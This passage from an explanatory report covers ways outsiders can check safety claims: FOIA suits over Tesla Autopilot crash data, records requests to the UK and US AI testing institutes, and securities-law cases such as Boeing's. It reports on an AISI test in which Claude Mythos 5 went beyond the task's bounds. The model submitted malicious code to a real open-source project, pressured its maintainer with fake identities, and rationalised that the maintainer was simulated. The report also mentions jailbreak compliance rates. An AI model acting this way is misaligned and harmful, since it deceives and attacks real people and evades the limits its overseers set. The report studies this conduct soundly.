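In the 5,714 cars with an exact mileage at installation, the rate rose 59%, from 0.76 deployments per million miles (32 / 42.0) to 1.21 (64 / 52.8). The size of the increase is very uncertain because there were so few crashes. If the crashes were independent, a 95% confidence interval for the ratio of the two rates runs from about 1.04 to 2.4.

Quality Control Systems Corp. also fitted a statistical model that adjusted for mileage. In that model, the odds of an airbag deployment were 2.4 times as high after installation, but cars driven further were less likely to crash, which is hard to believe. Whitfield suggested that the data may be too inaccurate to use, or that cars that crashed may have covered fewer miles because they were off the road for repairs. He wrote that his company was "not in a position to judge the trustworthiness of the data".

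There are other reasons not to conclude that Autosteer made the cars more dangerous. The 5,714 cars are 13% of the total, and they may not be typical, since nobody outside Tesla knows why their two readings agreed. The dataset also covers only cars that eventually received Autopilot. A car wrecked before receiving it would be missing from the data, along with its crash, which would make the "before" rate look too low. The effect may be small, but nobody can tell from the data how many such cars there were.

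Other biases could have favoured Autosteer. Tesla had switched on automatic emergency braking and collision warnings before it released Autosteer, so some of the "before" miles came from cars without those features. Both rates cover all driving, whether or not Autosteer was on. A better study would have compared these cars with others of the same model and year that never received Autopilot, but NHTSA did not ask Tesla for data on those.

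Insurance records show a smaller effect. The Highway Loss Data Institute, an insurance industry research group, found in 2018 that enabling Autopilot on the Model S was associated with 13% fewer collision claims. It found no significant effect on claims for injuries or for damage to other people's property.

### The replies from NHTSA and Tesla

NHTSA said it was reviewing Whitfield's report "with interest". It had already retreated from its claim in May 2018, before it released the data, calling the comparison "cursory" and saying it had not assessed whether Autosteer was effective or even in use when the crashes happened. Bryant Walker Smith, a law professor who studies automated vehicles, told Claims Journal that this was "not scandalous". He thought an overworked agency had made a rough calculation that took on more significance than anyone intended. That is plausible, but it does not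 explain why the agency then spent well over a year defending its decision to keep the data secret.

Tesla replied that the data covered only about 0.5% of the miles its cars had driven by 2019, and repeated that NHTSA had found no defect. The first point is a fair warning against applying the 59% increase to newer cars, but it doesn't support the 40% reduction, which came from the same data. By then Tesla was publishing its own crash rates. For the last quarter of 2018, it reported one crash per 2.9 million miles with Autopilot in use and one per 1.6 million without it, but outsiders had no spreadsheet they could use to check those figures.

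### Exemption 4 before and after 2019

NHTSA had refused the request under Exemption 4, which protects companies' confidential information from disclosure under the Freedom of Information Act. The Department of Justice divides the exemption into two categories. The first is trade secrets, which the federal appeals court in Washington defines narrowly as secret, commercially valuable plans, formulas, processes or devices used in making goods. That court ruled in 2001, in another case against NHTSA, that facts about how an airbag performs are not trade secrets. Counts of airbag deployments are presumably not trade secrets either.

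The second category is much larger. It covers information that is commercial or financial, comes from a person (which includes a company), and is privileged or confidential. Crash data that Tesla sends to a regulator will usually meet the first two conditions, since courts treat information as commercial if the company has a commercial interest in it. Most disputes are therefore about what counts as "confidential".

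When Whitfield sued, courts used a test from the 1974 case *National Parks*. Under that test, information was confidential only if disclosing it was likely to cause substantial harm to the company's competitive position (National Law Review, *U.S. Supreme Court Broadens FOIA Exemption 4 for ‘Confidential’ Materials*, 2019). NHTSA had to show this for mileage and airbag data, and it did not persuade the judge.

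The Supreme Court abandoned the "substantial competitive harm" test on June 24, 2019, seven months after NHTSA released the Tesla data. A South Dakota newspaper, the Argus Leader, had asked for the amount each grocery store received in food stamps. According to the Department of Justice's summary, *Food Mktg. Inst. v. Argus Leader Media* (2019), the majority found no basis for the test in the ordinary meaning of "confidential". It held that information is confidential at least where its owner customarily and actually keeps it private and the government has given an assurance of privacy. The first condition is always necessary, but the Court did not decide whether the second is, because the grocers met both.

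Justice Breyer, joined by two colleagues, agreed that the old test had gone too far but wanted to keep a weaker one, which would let an agency withhold information only if disclosure would cause "genuine harm" to the owner's economic or business interests. Otherwise, he argued, a company and an agency could keep information from the public simply because both preferred secrecy. The majority thought companies are more willing to give the government information when they trust it to protect that information. In *When Does the Government Have to Disclose Private Business Information* (2019), the Congressional Research Service said the decision could reduce disclosure to the public and perhaps increase disclosure to the government.

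Requesters can still argue about harm because Congress added a separate rule to the Act in 2016. Even if an exemption applies, an agency may withhold a record only if it reasonably foresees that disclosure would harm an interest the exemption protects. Several courts have read this rule as requiring something close to Breyer's "genuine harm" in Exemption 4 cases.

### Would the suit succeed today?

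The closest test is the Washington Post's lawsuit against NHTSA, which Law360 lists as filed in May 2024 and assigned to Judge Tanya S. Chutkan. The newspaper wanted the redacted parts of crash reports that manufacturers must file when a driver-assistance system was in use. Tesla objected that competitors could use the data to assess its hardware and software. *Elon Musk’s Tesla Cries ‘Competitive Harm’ Over Self-Driving Crash Data Disclosure* (Hurd, 2025) reports that Tesla also argued that competitors might draw mistaken conclusions from the data and use them to promote their own systems. NHTSA supported Tesla.

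The court ruled partly for each side on March 25, 2026, according to FOIA Advisor's *Court opinions* (2026) and Mealey's *Partial Judgment Granted To Tesla In FOIA Dispute Over Vehicle Safety Records* (2026).

| Information | Outcome |
|---|---|
| Hardware and software versions in Tesla's reports | NHTSA may withhold it |
| Tesla's written accounts of each crash | NHTSA may withhold them |
| The conditions in which Tesla's system is designed to operate | Unresolved, because NHTSA had not proved that disclosure would cause harm |
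| Information from other manufacturers | NHTSA had not justified its redactions |
| Exact crash locations | Unresolved, because the court needed more evidence about drivers' privacy |

The reasoning favours companies that have always been secretive. The court considered how Tesla treats its own information, so it made no difference if rivals were more open. Nor did it matter that Tesla owners can see some data about their own cars on a phone or touchscreen. NHTSA's habit of granting Tesla's confidentiality requests counted in Tesla's favour, because the company had come to rely on it. Companies have adapted to the new test. In a December 2025 letter to NHTSA, Tesla asked for confidential treatment of information that it "customarily treats" as "private, or at least closely held", a phrase from the *Argus Leader* opinion.

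Whitfield would therefore have a harder case today. Tesla had kept the mileage data private and NHTSA had promised to treat it as confidential, so the data would probably meet both of the Supreme Court's conditions. He would have to win on foreseeable harm. He could reasonably argue that a competitor would have learned little from crash counts for the old version of Autopilot, since the data ended in July 2016 and Tesla announced a substantial change to the hardware that October. But NHTSA would now need to show only genuine harm, and a judge who accepted Tesla's arguments about crash narratives might accept them about mileage too.

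Wolfe counted 12 public-records suits against NHTSA from 2007 to early 2019. Nine had ended with the agency having to produce records and three were pending, but all of them predate *Argus Leader*, so they are not much of a guide to later suits. The delay alone probably discourages most people. In 2017, complex requests to the agency had been pending for an average of 440 days, and few requesters have a lawyer willing to pursue a request.

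In May 2026, some weeks after the ruling, Tesla removed the redactions from its accounts of 17 crashes involving its robotaxis, which are a separate programme from the driver-assistance systems in the Post's case. Electrek's *Tesla finally reveals what happened in 17 'Robotaxi' crashes* found that in many of them another driver had hit a stationary Tesla, which means that much of the withheld information was favourable to the company. In two others, a remote operator had taken control and driven into a fence or a barricade. Tesla may now find it harder to claim that it customarily keeps such information private.

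### The 2026 dispute over Tesla's own figures

Tesla now makes much larger claims for Full Self-Driving, a more advanced driver-assistance system that still requires the driver to pay attention. Its chief financial officer reportedly called a car using the system "10x safer" than one driven by a human, and Elon Musk displayed a chart claiming "85% less crashes". In a letter to NHTSA published by Senator Markey's office (2026) on June 16, Senators Edward Markey and Richard Blumenthal called these figures misleading, largely on the strength of a Reuters investigation. They identified four problems:

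- Tesla counted crashes in its own cars in which an airbag deployed, but compared them with national figures for crashes after which a vehicle was towed away. The second group includes many milder crashes. Federal data on airbag deployments were available.
- It compared its fairly new cars with the average vehicle on US roads, which is much older and has fewer modern safety features.
- It attributed a crash to Full Self-Driving only if the system was on at impact or within the previous five seconds. NHTSA's reporting rule uses 30 seconds. A driver who takes over from a system that is making a mistake may crash more than five seconds later.
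- It relied on data sent automatically by the car, which may never arrive if the crash destroys the transmitter.

All four would make the system look safer than it is, though the senators did not estimate by how much. The first two affect comparisons with non-Tesla cars but not comparisons among Teslas. Whitfield had raised the fourth in 2019, when he asked how Tesla could know about every severe crash in areas with poor reception.

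A public-records suit could not settle this dispute, because NHTSA does not routinely collect the necessary data. Its reporting rule covers crashes but not the number of cars on the road or the miles they drive, so even complete crash reports would not yield a crash rate. NHTSA had the mileage data in 2017 only because it had asked Tesla for them during an investigation. The Freedom of Information Act covers only records that an agency holds, and the same limit applies to requests for records from government AI testers.

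NHTSA treats its crash reports as an early warning of defects, not as a way to compare companies. The senators want it to require companies to report the missing information, including miles travelled, and the data and methods behind any public safety claim. They also asked NHTSA to say by July 6, 2026 whether it had ever checked Tesla's figures or requested the data behind them. If NHTSA obtains that data, outsiders will be able to request it, but Tesla will probably invoke Exemption 4 again.

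## Government AI testers and requests for their files

NHTSA got its Tesla data through an investigation, but the two main government bodies that test AI models work mostly by agreement with developers. Their files contain what developers have chosen to share and records of the institutes' own tests.

### The UK and US institutes

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) is a research organisation within the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology. The government set it up in November 2023 as the AI Safety Institute and renamed it in February 2025. It has no statutory right to inspect models, so developers can refuse access. Jones (2026) reported in *Anthropic did not submit Mythos 5.1 to UK AI Security Institute* that Anthropic had released Claude Mythos 5.1 without submitting it to AISI, the first time the company had bypassed the institute. AISI tested the model later, when the results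 could no longer affect the release.

When a developer cooperates, AISI gets much more access than a customer does. It tested a snapshot of Claude Opus 4.5 before release, and it can ask developers to switch off their cyber classifiers, the filters that block dangerous hacking requests. For *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026), it read the full reasoning of every model it analysed. However, it does not learn much about training. The same study suggests that training which favours finishing a task may explain some bad behaviour, but the researchers lacked the information to test this properly.

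The US counterpart is the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology in the Department of Commerce. It was called the US AI Safety Institute until June 2025, when Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick renamed it and told it to make voluntary agreements with developers and lead unclassified evaluations of national security risks. Anthropic and OpenAI had already agreed in August 2024 to give the institute access to major new models before and after release. Vishwarupe and colleagues note that OpenAI's recent system cards list both CAISI and AISI as outside evaluators.

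Both institutes publish reports on some of their tests, including a joint one in November 2024 on an upgraded version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet. CAISI needed no agreement for its September 2025 evaluation of models from the Chinese company DeepSeek, because DeepSeek publishes its models' weights. CAISI found that DeepSeek's R1-0528 complied with 94% of overtly malicious requests under a common jailbreak, compared with 8% for American reference models. Lutnick used the results to warn against relying on foreign AI, so the government had a stake in the comparison. Anyone with the prompts and the grading rules could rerun the DeepSeek half of the comparison on the same weights.

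### Two sets of results on Claude Mythos Preview

Anthropic at first offered Claude Mythos Preview only to selected partners, so most outsiders could not test it as customers. AISI was able to test it, and both AISI and Anthropic published results.

Anthropic wrote in its risk report that Mythos Preview appeared to be the best-aligned model it had released, though the model sometimes took concerning actions to get round obstacles. Alignment here means how reliably a model acts as intended, including staying within the limits it has been given. *Reckless Agentic Behavior*, a summary of part of the model's system card, gives the company's figures for destructive actions. *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*, from the UK government's AISI, covers hacking skill, and Tech Jacks Solutions' *UK AISI Appraisal Finds Frontier AI Exceeds Autonomous Cybersecurity Benchmarks*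 reports an update from May 2026.

| Tester | What it tested | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Destructive actions on production systems, the ones in live use | Failure rate of 0.8%, against 8.2% for Opus 4.6 and 25.0% for Opus 4.5 |
| AISI | Separate hacking challenges | Continued improvement over earlier models |
| AISI | Simulated attacks with many steps | Significant improvement over earlier models |
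| AISI | "The Last Ones", one of those simulated attacks | 6 successes, reportedly in 10 attempts |

Anthropic's 0.8% concerns how often the model does damage that nobody asked for, while AISI's six out of ten concerns whether it can carry out an attack when that is its task. A model can score low on the first and high on the second, so neither result confirms or undermines the other. Both testers agree that Mythos Preview was a much stronger hacker than its predecessors.

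A careful reader could tell these tests apart from their descriptions, but would find it harder to distinguish the two testers' work on misbehaviour. AISI tested whether Mythos Preview sabotages AI safety research, both unprompted and when it takes over a task in which the sabotage has already begun. Anthropic also restarted its model partway through existing records, but it used records of coding sessions and looked for destructive actions. Someone who saw one percentage from each could easily mistake them for two runs of the same test.

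Another difficulty is that AISI ran its sabotage tests on pre-release snapshots, which may not have behaved like the final model. According to *Reckless Agentic Behavior*, Anthropic's behavioural audit found cases of earlier versions of Mythos taking destructive actions without disclosing them, but none in the final version.

Ten attempts is also a small sample. If the attempts were independent, a 95% confidence interval for a success rate of six in ten runs from about 26% to 88%. Six successes are enough to show that the model can complete the attack, which matters most for a dangerous capability, but they would be a poor basis for ranking Mythos Preview against a model that succeeded four times in ten.

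### The July 2026 incident

AISI's tests have also found behaviour that a developer's own tests had missed. AISI's *Incident Report* describes how its security team noticed unusual data leaving a test system on July 28, 2026. The institute had run seven models a total of 122 times on two simulated networks it was comparing. In ten of those runs, a model had acted against real people or organisations on the live internet. AISI counted 19 such actions, 17 by Claude Mythos 5 and two by OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol.

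In the most serious case, Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to an open-source project unrelated to the test. It then used fake identities to press the project's maintainer to accept the code. The maintainer refused, and AISI found no evidence of harm.

AISI had deliberately allowed internet access and had the cyber classifiers switched off, as it normally does to measure a model's full ability. In some runs the instructions also contained a mistake that ruled out the intended solution. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that Mythos 5 tried the forbidden route in seven of the ten runs with the faulty instructions. AISI accepted that its own choices had partly enabled the behaviour, but not that the mistake fully explained it, because the model had also gone out of bounds in some runs where it had what it needed to solve the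 task properly.

Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports unsanctioned actions in nine of 43 Mythos 5 runs. This is consistent with AISI's count of ten, since the tenth run was GPT-5.6 Sol's. The resulting rate of 21% applies to one very hard challenge with safeguards off and does not show how often the model would take such actions for a customer.

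At first Anthropic treated the incident mainly as a lesson about testing. In a statement quoted in Axios' *Safety testers find more examples of OpenAI, Anthropic models hacking during testing* (2026), it called for a broader conversation about how to evaluate AI agents safely. By October it was calling the model's conduct "a severe form of dishonesty". According to Bot Mutiny's *Claude Mythos 5 Fake Identities in UK AISI Test* (2026), Anthropic said it had never seen this kind of social engineering against real people in an earlier incident or in its own evaluations. The incident probably also affected a published safety judgement. In the Mythos 5.1 system card, Anthropic rated the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment as "low rather than very low", citing recent disclosures about incidents in cybersecurity evaluations as the reason.

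### Two analyses of the same transcripts

AISI and Anthropic each published a study of the incident on October 23, 2026. A few researchers on each side could read the unredacted transcripts, and a larger group could read redacted ones. Both teams therefore worked from the same raw record, which outsiders can almost never do when they check a developer's safety figure. The teams were not fully independent, because they shared and discussed their findings as they worked. Each also had its own work to defend, because AISI had designed the test and Anthropic had trained the model.

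Järviniemi and colleagues at AISI restarted the run from just before Mythos 5 submitted the malicious code. In long tasks, software periodically replaces the record of a model's earlier work with a summary. The researchers added hints or explicit statements to this summary that the maintainer was a real person with no connection to the test. They then either let the model continue for up to 50 turns, with a simulator in place of the internet, or asked it about the maintainer and the scope of the task.

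On average, it took roughly four additions with facts about the maintainer before Mythos 5, in most samples, described an attack as out of scope and harmful to a real person. Yet it attacked in every sample, even with 16 additions. When the researchers also inserted a section telling it not to attack, it attacked in only 3 of 25 samples.

Anthropic also replayed the run many times without real internet access, but starting from several points in it. Its results, as Bot Mutiny reports them, look quite different from AISI's until one compares the starting points.

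| Tester | Where the replay started | Change to the record | Effect on Mythos 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Early, before the attack | Model's earlier reasoning now noted possible harm to real people | Began the attack in 13% of replays, down from 83% |
| Anthropic | Middle or late in the attack | Transcript now showed that the developers were real | Stopped by itself in 5% of replays, up from 2% |
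| AISI | Just before submitting the code | Up to 16 statements that the maintainer was real | Attacked in every sample |
| AISI | Just before submitting the code | The same statements and an instruction not to attack | Attacked in 3 of 25 samples |

Read alone, Anthropic's 13% suggests that a reminder about real people largely solves the problem, while AISI's result suggests that it does nothing. Both could be right because the timing differs. When AISI restarted the run, the model had already chosen its target and prepared the code, and Anthropic's late replays agree with AISI's. Timing may not be the whole explanation, because the edits also differed in kind. Anthropic's early edit put a concern about harm into the model's own reasoning, while AISI's gave the model facts.

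The two teams offer different but compatible explanations. Anthropic suggests a kind of "momentum", in which a model that has started an attack rarely stops. AISI suspects "motivated reasoning", meaning that the model reaches whatever conclusion lets it finish the task. When the researchers asked Mythos 5 whether the maintainer was real, it often gave bad reasons for saying no. For example, it took the project's instructions for AI coding assistants as a sign that the maintainer was an AI agent, although many human programmers use such assistants. The researchers listed 15 kinds of clearly invalid argument, all of which pointed towards a simulated maintainer.

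That pattern is suggestive, but it is weaker evidence than it looks. The maintainer really was a person, so anyone arguing that he or she was one had good evidence available and less need for bad arguments. Mythos 5's more frequent use of invalid arguments than less capable Anthropic models is better evidence, because a simple lack of ability would hardly explain it. Mythos 5 also called the maintainer simulated more often the longer it worked on the task, which would also fit Anthropic's idea of momentum.

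The main disagreement is about newer models. Anthropic found that several of them, including Mythos 5.1 and Opus 5.5, began the attack in 0% to 13% of replays, and XenoSpectrum reports that the company thinks better alignment training may have contributed. AISI built a separate test of 100 simulated hacking challenges and measured how often each model tried to deliver malicious code to someone outside the task. Mythos 5 did so in 60% of samples, GPT-6 Astra in 32%, Opus 4.8 in 8%, GPT-5.6 Sol in 7%, and Opus 5, Mythos 5.1, Opus 5.5 and GPT-5.5 in 1% or fewer.

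AISI is reluctant to credit training for the improvement. Only 2% of Mythos 5's samples raised the possibility that it was in an alignment test. The newer Anthropic models' samples did so far more often, which may explain their better behaviour. GPT-6 Astra's 32% is uncertain for a related reason: 89% of its samples described its tool results as fabricated, so it might act differently on the real internet. Järviniemi and colleagues still recommend that testers treat bad behaviour as important evidence even when a model's output describes the situation as a simulation, because Mythos 5 produced similar statements while it was attacking a real person.

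AISI's own results also give reason not to rely on a single low figure. In the 100 challenges, Mythos 5.1 attempted delivery in 0.3% of samples and GPT-5.5 in none. But when the researchers started the same two models at the point just before the attack in the replay of the July incident, both frequently went ahead with it, even in circumstances where they said, when asked directly, that it would harm real people. Of the seven models in that experiment, only Opus 5.5 did not.

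Järviniemi and colleagues published the edited summary and their list of invalid arguments, so readers can question their judgement on both. A customer could not repeat the experiment, because it required models without cyber classifiers and access to the models' full reasoning. AISI is giving the transcripts to METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, for an independent review.

### Requesting AISI's files

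AISI is part of a government department, so the UK's Freedom of Information Act 2000 covers it. Parliament can leave research bodies outside the Act, as it did with the Advanced Research and Invention Agency in 2022. Anyone can make a request, and the department normally has 20 working days to reply. It can refuse if finding the records would take more than 24 hours of staff time. A requester can appeal a refusal to the Information Commissioner and then to a tribunal, which is much cheaper than the federal lawsuit that Whitfield's company had to bring.

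Several exemptions could stand in the way.

| Section of the Act | What it protects | Does the department have to weigh the public interest? |
|---|---|---|
| 22A | Continuing research that someone plans to publish, if early release would do harm | Yes |
| 23 | Information from or about the security services, including GCHQ | No |
| 24 | Information withheld to safeguard national security | Yes |
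| 41 | Information from someone else, if releasing it would be a breach of confidence that a court would act on | Not under the Act, but a strong public interest can defeat the claim of confidence itself |
| 43 | Trade secrets, and information likely to harm someone's commercial interests | Yes |

Developers would probably rely on section 41 for documents they gave AISI in confidence, such as unpublished details of a model or its safeguards. A requester would have a hard time getting these records, which are also the ones an outsider would most need to rerun a developer's test.

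The agreements between AISI and developers may be easier to obtain. Section 41 applies only to information that the authority obtained from someone else. In a 2006 case about Derry City Council's contract with the airline Ryanair, the Information Tribunal held that terms agreed between two parties are not information that one obtained from the other. By that reasoning, a promise of confidentiality in an access agreement would not by itself keep the agreement secret. The department could still argue that publication would harm the developer's commercial interests, but it would have to show the likely harm and weigh it against the public interest.

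AISI's own test scores should also fall outside section 41, since the institute produced them. It is less clear that transcripts fall outside it, because a developer could argue that they consist largely of text its model generated and sent to AISI. The transcripts of the July incident raise further problems because they contain attack methods, which the department could withhold to prevent crime, and the personal details of people the model targeted.

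A narrow request would be more likely to succeed. AISI could release a list of runs, with the model version, number of attempts and outcome of each, without revealing an attack. An outsider could use the list to recalculate a rate like six out of ten and check whether AISI had excluded any runs, but not whether it had graded them correctly. The list would not help check Anthropic's 0.8%, because AISI has no reason to hold records of a test Anthropic ran in-house.

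### Requesting CAISI's files

CAISI is subject to the US Freedom of Information Act through its parent agency, and the act's Exemption 4 would protect much of what developers give CAISI in confidence. The exemption does not obviously cover scores from tests that CAISI ran itself, because those scores did not come from a developer.

A separate law, the Federal Technology Transfer Act of 1986, can fill the gap. It lets an agency sign a cooperative research and development agreement, or CRADA, with a company. The agency must not disclose confidential commercial information that the company provides under the agreement. It may also withhold its own results for up to five years if they would have been confidential had the company provided them. By then the developer will probably have retired the model, so the scores will be mostly of historical interest.

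The form of CAISI's agreements determines how much of its work has this protection. The companies and universities that joined the institute's research consortium had to sign CRADAs. The institute described its 2024 agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI as memoranda of understanding, and a memorandum that is not also a CRADA would not provide the five-year protection. It would therefore be sensible to request the agreements first, since the requester would learn which rules apply to everything else.

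It is unclear whether anyone has obtained the records of a model test from either institute, but a related request to AISI's parent department has succeeded. In March 2025 the magazine *New Scientist* used the Freedom of Information Act to obtain and publish ChatGPT conversations by Peter Kyle, then the minister in charge of the department. He had asked, among other things, which podcasts he should appear on. An exchange with a chatbot can therefore be a public record, but in this case the department did not have to protect a developer's confidential material or a dangerous test, as it would with AISI's files.

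## Safety claims under securities law

Securities law applies to the company itself, unlike a records request. It makes a company that sells shares to the public liable for what it tells investors, and it lets the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) demand the evidence behind a statement.

Before selling shares to the American public, a company files a registration statement, usually on Form S-1. Afterwards it files annual and quarterly reports. SEC rules prescribe the contents, which include audited accounts, trends that management knows could affect results, and "risk factors", the main reasons an investment could go wrong. The rules do not require the results of safety tests, though other laws now require some developers to publish safety information (see "Laws that order companies to open their data or models").

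Buyers of newly registered shares can sue under section 11 of the Securities Act of 1933 if the registration statement was materially false or misleading, and they do not have to prove that the company knew this. Rule 10b-5 covers almost any public statement that could influence investors, which might include a system card, but private plaintiffs must show that the speaker meant to deceive or was reckless. The SEC can also punish negligent misstatements in the sale of securities.

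Auditors check a company's accounts and read the rest of its annual report for conflicts with them, but they do not test the report's technical claims. The SEC does not vouch for a prospectus either. The cover of Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) carries the standard notice that no regulator has "passed upon the accuracy or adequacy" of the document.

Mining is an exception, with SEC disclosure rules that have no equivalent for AI refusal rates. A company that reports material ore reserves must rely on a "qualified person", such as an experienced geologist, and file that person's technical report, which describes the sampling and the method of estimation. The expert may be an employee, but outsiders can at least criticise the method.

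### Materiality, puffery and predictions

A false statement leads to liability only if it is material. Under the Supreme Court's test in *TSC Industries v. Northway* (1976), a fact is material if a reasonable investor would probably see it as significantly altering the "total mix" of information available. For events that may never happen, courts consider both the probability and the size of the effect, so an unlikely catastrophe can be material.

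A fact can be material without being statistically significant. Matrixx, a drug company, had received reports that some users of its cold remedy Zicam lost their sense of smell. It argued that there were too few reports to matter to investors. In 2011 the Supreme Court unanimously refused to make statistical significance a requirement for materiality. By the same reasoning, a handful of serious incidents in AI tests could be material even if they are too few to give a good estimate of the underlying rate.

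Materiality, however, depends on what matters to investors rather than the public. An error in a biology score might worry a biosecurity expert without affecting the share price. Such an error is more likely to be material at Anthropic, whose business depends on selling access to its models, than at Microsoft or Alphabet, which have many other businesses.

Puffery is praise too vague for a reasonable investor to rely on, and courts usually dismiss lawsuits based on it. The Private Securities Litigation Reform Act of 1995 separately protects predictions. A company is not liable in private suits over a forward-looking statement if it labels the statement as such and adds meaningful warnings, or if the plaintiff cannot prove that the speaker knew the statement was false. This protection does not apply to initial public offerings or to suits brought by the SEC.

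Here is how courts would probably treat four invented statements:

| Statement by a developer | Probable treatment |
|---|---|
| "Safety is at the heart of everything we do" | Puffery |
| "Our next model will resist 99% of jailbreaks" | A prediction, which the 1995 Act may protect |
| "We believe the model poses very little risk" | An opinion, misleading if the company does not hold it or hides facts that undercut its basis |
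| "The model refused 94% of 200 harmful prompts" | A fact, which can lead to liability if it is false or misleading, and material |

A correct number can still mislead. The invented developer from earlier measured 94% with a lenient grader and would have got 87% with a strict one. If it knew about the 87% and had promised to release only models above 90%, shareholders could call the published rate a half-truth. They would have a much weaker case if it had published no rate, because the Supreme Court held in *Macquarie Infrastructure v. Moab Partners* (2024) that pure silence does not violate the part of Rule 10b-5 that private plaintiffs mostly rely on.

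### Boeing and the 737 MAX

A regulator has already punished Boeing for false assurances about safety. Boeing's 737 MAX had a flight-control function, MCAS, that could push the nose down on its own. In October 2018, a Lion Air MAX crashed in Indonesia, killing all 189 people on board.

About a month later Boeing issued a press release about the Indonesian government's preliminary report. According to Compliance Chief 360's *SEC*, the chief executive, Dennis Muilenburg, edited and approved the release, which highlighted only certain aspects of the report. The passages Boeing chose pointed towards the pilots and the airline's maintenance. Boeing also assured the public that the plane was "as safe as any airplane that has ever flown the skies", which the SEC quoted in *Boeing to Pay $200 Million to Settle SEC Charges* (2022). By then an internal review had concluded that MCAS posed an "airplane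 safety issue", and Boeing had begun to redesign it.

A second MAX crashed in Ethiopia in March 2019, bringing the total deaths to 346. In April, Muilenburg told investors and reporters that there had been no gap in the plane's certification process. By then, Boeing had found documents suggesting that it had not told the aviation regulator everything about MCAS.

The SEC (2022) announced charges against Boeing and Muilenburg in September 2022, nearly four years after the press release. Boeing agreed to pay $200 million and Muilenburg $1 million, without admitting or denying the findings. The money went towards a fund for harmed investors. In its order, excerpted in NYU Law's enforcement database, the SEC alleged a "failure to exercise reasonable care" rather than deliberate fraud. DW's *Boeing to pay $200 million over misleading info on 737 MAX* (2022) also describes the charge as negligence.

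The SEC said Boeing knew of a specific problem when it offered the assurance "as safe as any airplane." To show this, the SEC compared internal documents with public statements, which this report calls a review. The assurance sounds like puffery, and a court might have sided with Boeing on that point if the case had gone to trial. The SEC's order gave outsiders no crash probabilities, simulator results or other raw data, and Boeing's assurance contained no number to recalculate.

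The most useful number came from a House committee, which in December 2019 published a Federal Aviation Administration analysis made after the first crash. The agency had estimated that, without a fix, the MAX fleet could suffer about 15 more fatal crashes over its lifetime. It assumed that 99 crews in 100 would respond correctly if MCAS misfired. If crashes rise in proportion to the share of crews who fail, changing that assumption to 98 in 100 doubles the estimate to about 30. Readers still could not derive the assumption from pilot data, but they could see how much the estimate depended on it.

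### The SEC's "AI washing" cases

"AI washing" means exaggerating what a product does with AI. The SEC began bringing cases about it in March 2024, and four of them show how the agency established, or tried to establish, that the claims were false.

| Company | Claim | Evidence against it | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Delphia, an investment adviser | Its AI used clients' data to pick investments | Delphia admitted to SEC examiners in 2021 that it had not used the data and had no algorithm to do so | $225,000 penalty |
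| Global Predictions, an investment adviser | It was the "first regulated AI financial advisor" | It could not produce documents to support the claim | $175,000 penalty |
| Presto Automation, a listed restaurant-technology company | Its drive-through voice system removed the need for human order-taking | Most orders needed human help, much of it from workers abroad | No penalty, partly because of its finances |
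| Nate, a private shopping app | Its AI completed online purchases without human help | The SEC alleged that contractors made the purchases by hand and that the automation rate was essentially zero | Civil and criminal charges against the founder in April 2025 |

None of these cases concerned safety or required rerunning a test. The SEC could ask whether an algorithm existed or who was placing the orders. A doubtful refusal rate would be harder to check, because the SEC would need the model's stored answers and someone able to grade them.

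As an investment adviser, Global Predictions also had to be able to substantiate factual claims in its advertisements when the SEC asked. This rule does not apply to AI developers in general. A similar rule for safety figures would require developers to keep the records needed for a reanalysis, but they would have to show those records only to the regulator.

### Tesla's shareholders and the wait for documents

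Tesla's driver-assistance claims, the subject of Whitfield's Autosteer reanalysis, also led to a shareholder suit, *Lamontagne v. Tesla*. In February 2023 Tesla recalled more than 362,000 vehicles because its Full Self-Driving software could cause crashes, and its share price fell. Shareholders sued in California that month, alleging that the company and Elon Musk had overstated for four years how safe and capable the technology was.

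Judge Araceli Martínez-Olguín dismissed the complaint on September 30, 2024, but allowed the shareholders to amend it. She treated some statements as protected predictions or puffery. For others, she found that the shareholders had not adequately alleged that the statements were false or that the speakers knew it. Because she ruled only on the complaint, she did not decide whether Tesla's safety figures were accurate.

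The 1995 Act makes such an outcome likely. Plaintiffs must plead specific facts that show why each statement was false and, in a fraud case, that support a strong inference of intent. But the Act normally pauses discovery, when each side must hand over documents, until the judge has ruled on the motion to dismiss. Shareholders therefore need evidence of what a company knew before they can force it to hand over its documents, so they rely on former employees, leaks, journalists and regulators. Congress reasonably wanted to stop lawyers from suing whenever a share price fell and then searching the company's files for a reason, but the rule also blocks plaintiffs whose suspicions are correct.

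The court dismissed the Tesla case 19 months after the complaint. Whitfield waited slightly longer for the Autosteer data, but his suit made the data public. Even shareholders whose cases survive a motion to dismiss may never publish what they find, because courts commonly let companies mark documents confidential and most surviving cases settle before trial.

Shareholders of a Delaware corporation can get around the freeze by demanding to inspect its books and records, if they have a proper purpose such as investigating misconduct. Boeing's shareholders used this right to get more than 44,000 documents before they filed their full complaint against its directors, who settled for $237.5 million. But in 2025 Delaware narrowed the right mostly to formal records, such as board minutes and materials. Anthropic is a Delaware corporation, so its shareholders might obtain a board presentation about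 a test, but probably not the test transcripts.

They could not force this by vote either, because Anthropic's founders control a special share with 50.1% of the votes on most matters that go to stockholders.

### Frontier developers on the stock market

Alphabet, Amazon, Meta and Microsoft have been publicly traded for years. SpaceX, which owns the developer of the Grok models, went public in June 2026 and raised a record $75 billion. Anthropic broke that record in November by raising $81.3 billion, according to CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO* (2026). Anthropic (2026) priced the shares at $83 on November 18, the day its registration took effect, and expected trading to start the next day.

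OpenAI has taken only the first step toward listing. It submitted a draft S-1 in June, but the draft is confidential (CBS News, *OpenAI says it filed confidential IPO*, 2026). At the time, OpenAI had made no final decision on when to list (Wehner, *OpenAI signals potential stock market debut while weighing private-company advantages*, 2026).

The older listed companies mostly discuss AI risk in general terms. Microsoft, for instance, has warned in its annual reports that algorithms may be flawed and datasets biased. The risk factors in Anthropic's S-1 run to 69,800 words, compared with 15,600 in Meta's filing, according to Mills (2026), *Anthropic's IPO outlines AI's extraordinary risks*.

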